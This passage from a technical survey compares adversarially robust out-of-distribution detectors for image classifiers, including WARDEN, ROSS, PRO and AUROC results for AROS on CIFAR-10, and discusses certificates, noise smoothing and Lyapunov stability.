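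Adversarial training can provide half of such a bound, by limiting how easily an attacker can cause false alarms. Chen and colleagues show that if training keeps the loss on attacked normal images low, the network's maximum softmax confidence on those images cannot fall far. The loss is −log of the probability of the true class, so a loss of at most 0.5 means a probability of at least *e*^−0.5, or about 0.61. This does not stop an attacker from making a deer look familiar, because the network never trained on unfamiliar images and nothing limits how high its confidence on them can rise.

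*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) shows that a one-sided guarantee can mean little. Its detector, WARDEN, keeps learning from incoming data and has certified limits on false alarms and on how many anomalous examples enter its memory. The paper tests WARDEN by moving the features of each anomalous input part of the way towards the nearest normal example.

| Share of the distance moved | Mean FPR | TPR |
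|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.8% | 61.5% |
| 25% | 4.9% | 21.6% |
| 50% | 4.5% | 4.1% |
| 75% | 4.5% | 0.4% |

Both certificates held throughout, even though the detector stopped detecting anything. Missing an input that has moved 75% of the way may be unavoidable, because it is almost normal by this measure, but the TPR had already fallen by two thirds at 25%. A real attacker would also have to find an image that produces the altered features, which the test did not require.

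### Smoothing the score with noise

Even without a usable certificate, researchers can try to make novelty scores harder to attack. The scores have room to improve, since Lorenz and colleagues rated only two of their 16 post-hoc scores as even partly robust to adversarial examples. Both were versions of the Mahalanobis distance.

ROSS, the method by Stoica and colleagues that scores 25 noisy copies of each image, borrows the idea of randomised smoothing but comes with no certified radius. It takes the median *m* of the 25 scores and their typical deviation σ from that median. A higher score means a more normal image here, the reverse of the usual convention in these pages. Let *t* be the value that 95% of normal images exceed. Then

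$$S_{\text{ROSS}} = \min(t,m) + \max(0,\,m-t)\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\sigma}\right)$$

With *t* = 0.80, λ = 0.05 and a median of 0.90, a stable image with σ = 0.01 scores 1.40, while an unstable one with σ = 0.10 scores 0.95. An image scores above *t* exactly when its median does, so the bonus cannot change any decision at the threshold *t* and helps only at stricter thresholds.

Stoica and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 detectors in both directions, making normal images look anomalous and anomalous images look normal. These are the AUROCs, with the limit on the attacker's changes given in brightness levels. PRO and ROSS both build on a score that estimates an input's distance from the classifier's decision boundary.

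| Score | Normal made strange, 4 levels | Unfamiliar made normal, 4 levels | Normal made strange, 8 levels | Unfamiliar made normal, 8 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.487 | 0.251 | 0.279 | 0.038 |
| PRO | 0.724 | 0.476 | 0.541 | 0.196 |
| ROSS | 0.743 | 0.746 | 0.591 | 0.588 |

PRO lowers the network's confidence before scoring an image, which protects it somewhat against one direction of attack but much less against the other. ROSS does about equally well against both, but at 8 levels it is only slightly better than chance.

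More noise does not solve this. For another version of ROSS, the amount of noise determined whether the detector worked well on ordinary images or under attack, and no setting achieved both:

| Noise (standard deviation, scale 0–1) | No attack | Unfamiliar made normal, 8 levels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.912 | 0.189 |
| 0.05 | 0.896 | 0.439 |
| 0.1 | 0.847 | 0.543 |
| 0.25 | 0.588 | 0.505 |

The AUROCs under attack are probably too high, because the main attacks followed the gradient of the underlying score rather than that of ROSS. Stoica and colleagues also attacked ROSS directly, averaging over the noise, but this was about 3 percentage points less effective, which they attribute to imprecise gradients. Since the direct attack did worse than the indirect one, a better direct attack may exist.

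Computing time rose only from 9.6 to 11.4 milliseconds per image, because a graphics card can process 25 tiny images at once. A 1600 × 900 frame has about 1,400 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so processing 25 copies of it would probably add much more computing time in a vehicle.

### Features that return to a stable point

In *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, Mirzaei and Mathis (2024) train the network itself to resist small changes. Their method, AROS, passes the image's features *z* through a layer that changes them over time according to the equation *dz/dt* = *h*(*z*). A point where *h*(*z*) = 0 is an equilibrium, and it is stable if nearby features move back towards it. For example, if *dz/dt* = −2(*z* − 3), the equilibrium is 3, and a disturbance of 1 shrinks to 0.14 after one unit of time.

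AROS aims to make normal and unfamiliar images settle at different stable points, so that the effect of a small attack fades before the final decision. Training starts with an adversarially trained classifier. AROS fits a Gaussian to the features of each class and draws artificial "unfamiliar" features from its unlikely regions, so it needs no real unfamiliar images. It then learns to separate the real features from the artificial ones, with extra loss terms that encourage stability. A linear system is stable if every diagonal entry of its matrix is negative and its absolute value exceeds the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row.

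The AUROCs below are for CIFAR-10 as the normal data and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data. DHM is a detector designed for unattacked images, and RODEO is an earlier robust detector that uses additional data. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8 brightness levels.

| Detector | No attack | Random noise | PGD, 1,000 steps | Adaptive AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DHM | 1.000 | 0.577 | 0.018 | 0.000 |
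| RODEO | 0.756 | 0.586 | 0.378 | 0.323 |
| AROS | 0.882 | 0.843 | 0.801 | 0.764 |

These results under attack are much better than those of ROSS, and PGD targeted the detector's own score. AROS also performed far better under random noise, which matters for ordinary sensor data. The tradeoff is lower accuracy without an attack. Over 15 pairs of datasets, AROS had an average AUROC of 0.820 on unaltered images, compared with 0.934 for DHM. Its average under PGD was 0.740. AROS also requires a specially trained network, so engineers cannot simply add it to a finished one.

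The stability terms account for most of the gain. When Mirzaei and Mathis replaced them with an ordinary loss, the AUROC under PGD fell from 0.801 to 0.176. Without the adversarially trained classifier, the AUROC under PGD was 0.567, although the AUROC on unaltered images rose slightly to 0.901.

The stability theorems behind AROS do not provide a certificate. They guarantee that features close enough to a stable point will return to it, but they do not specify how close, or bound how far a change in the pixels moves the features before they reach that layer. The loss encourages stability but does not ensure it for new images. The evidence for AROS therefore comes from the attacks that Mirzaei and Mathis tried. On this pair of datasets, its FPR at a TPR of 95% was already 39.3% without an attack, and PGD raised it to 45.2%.
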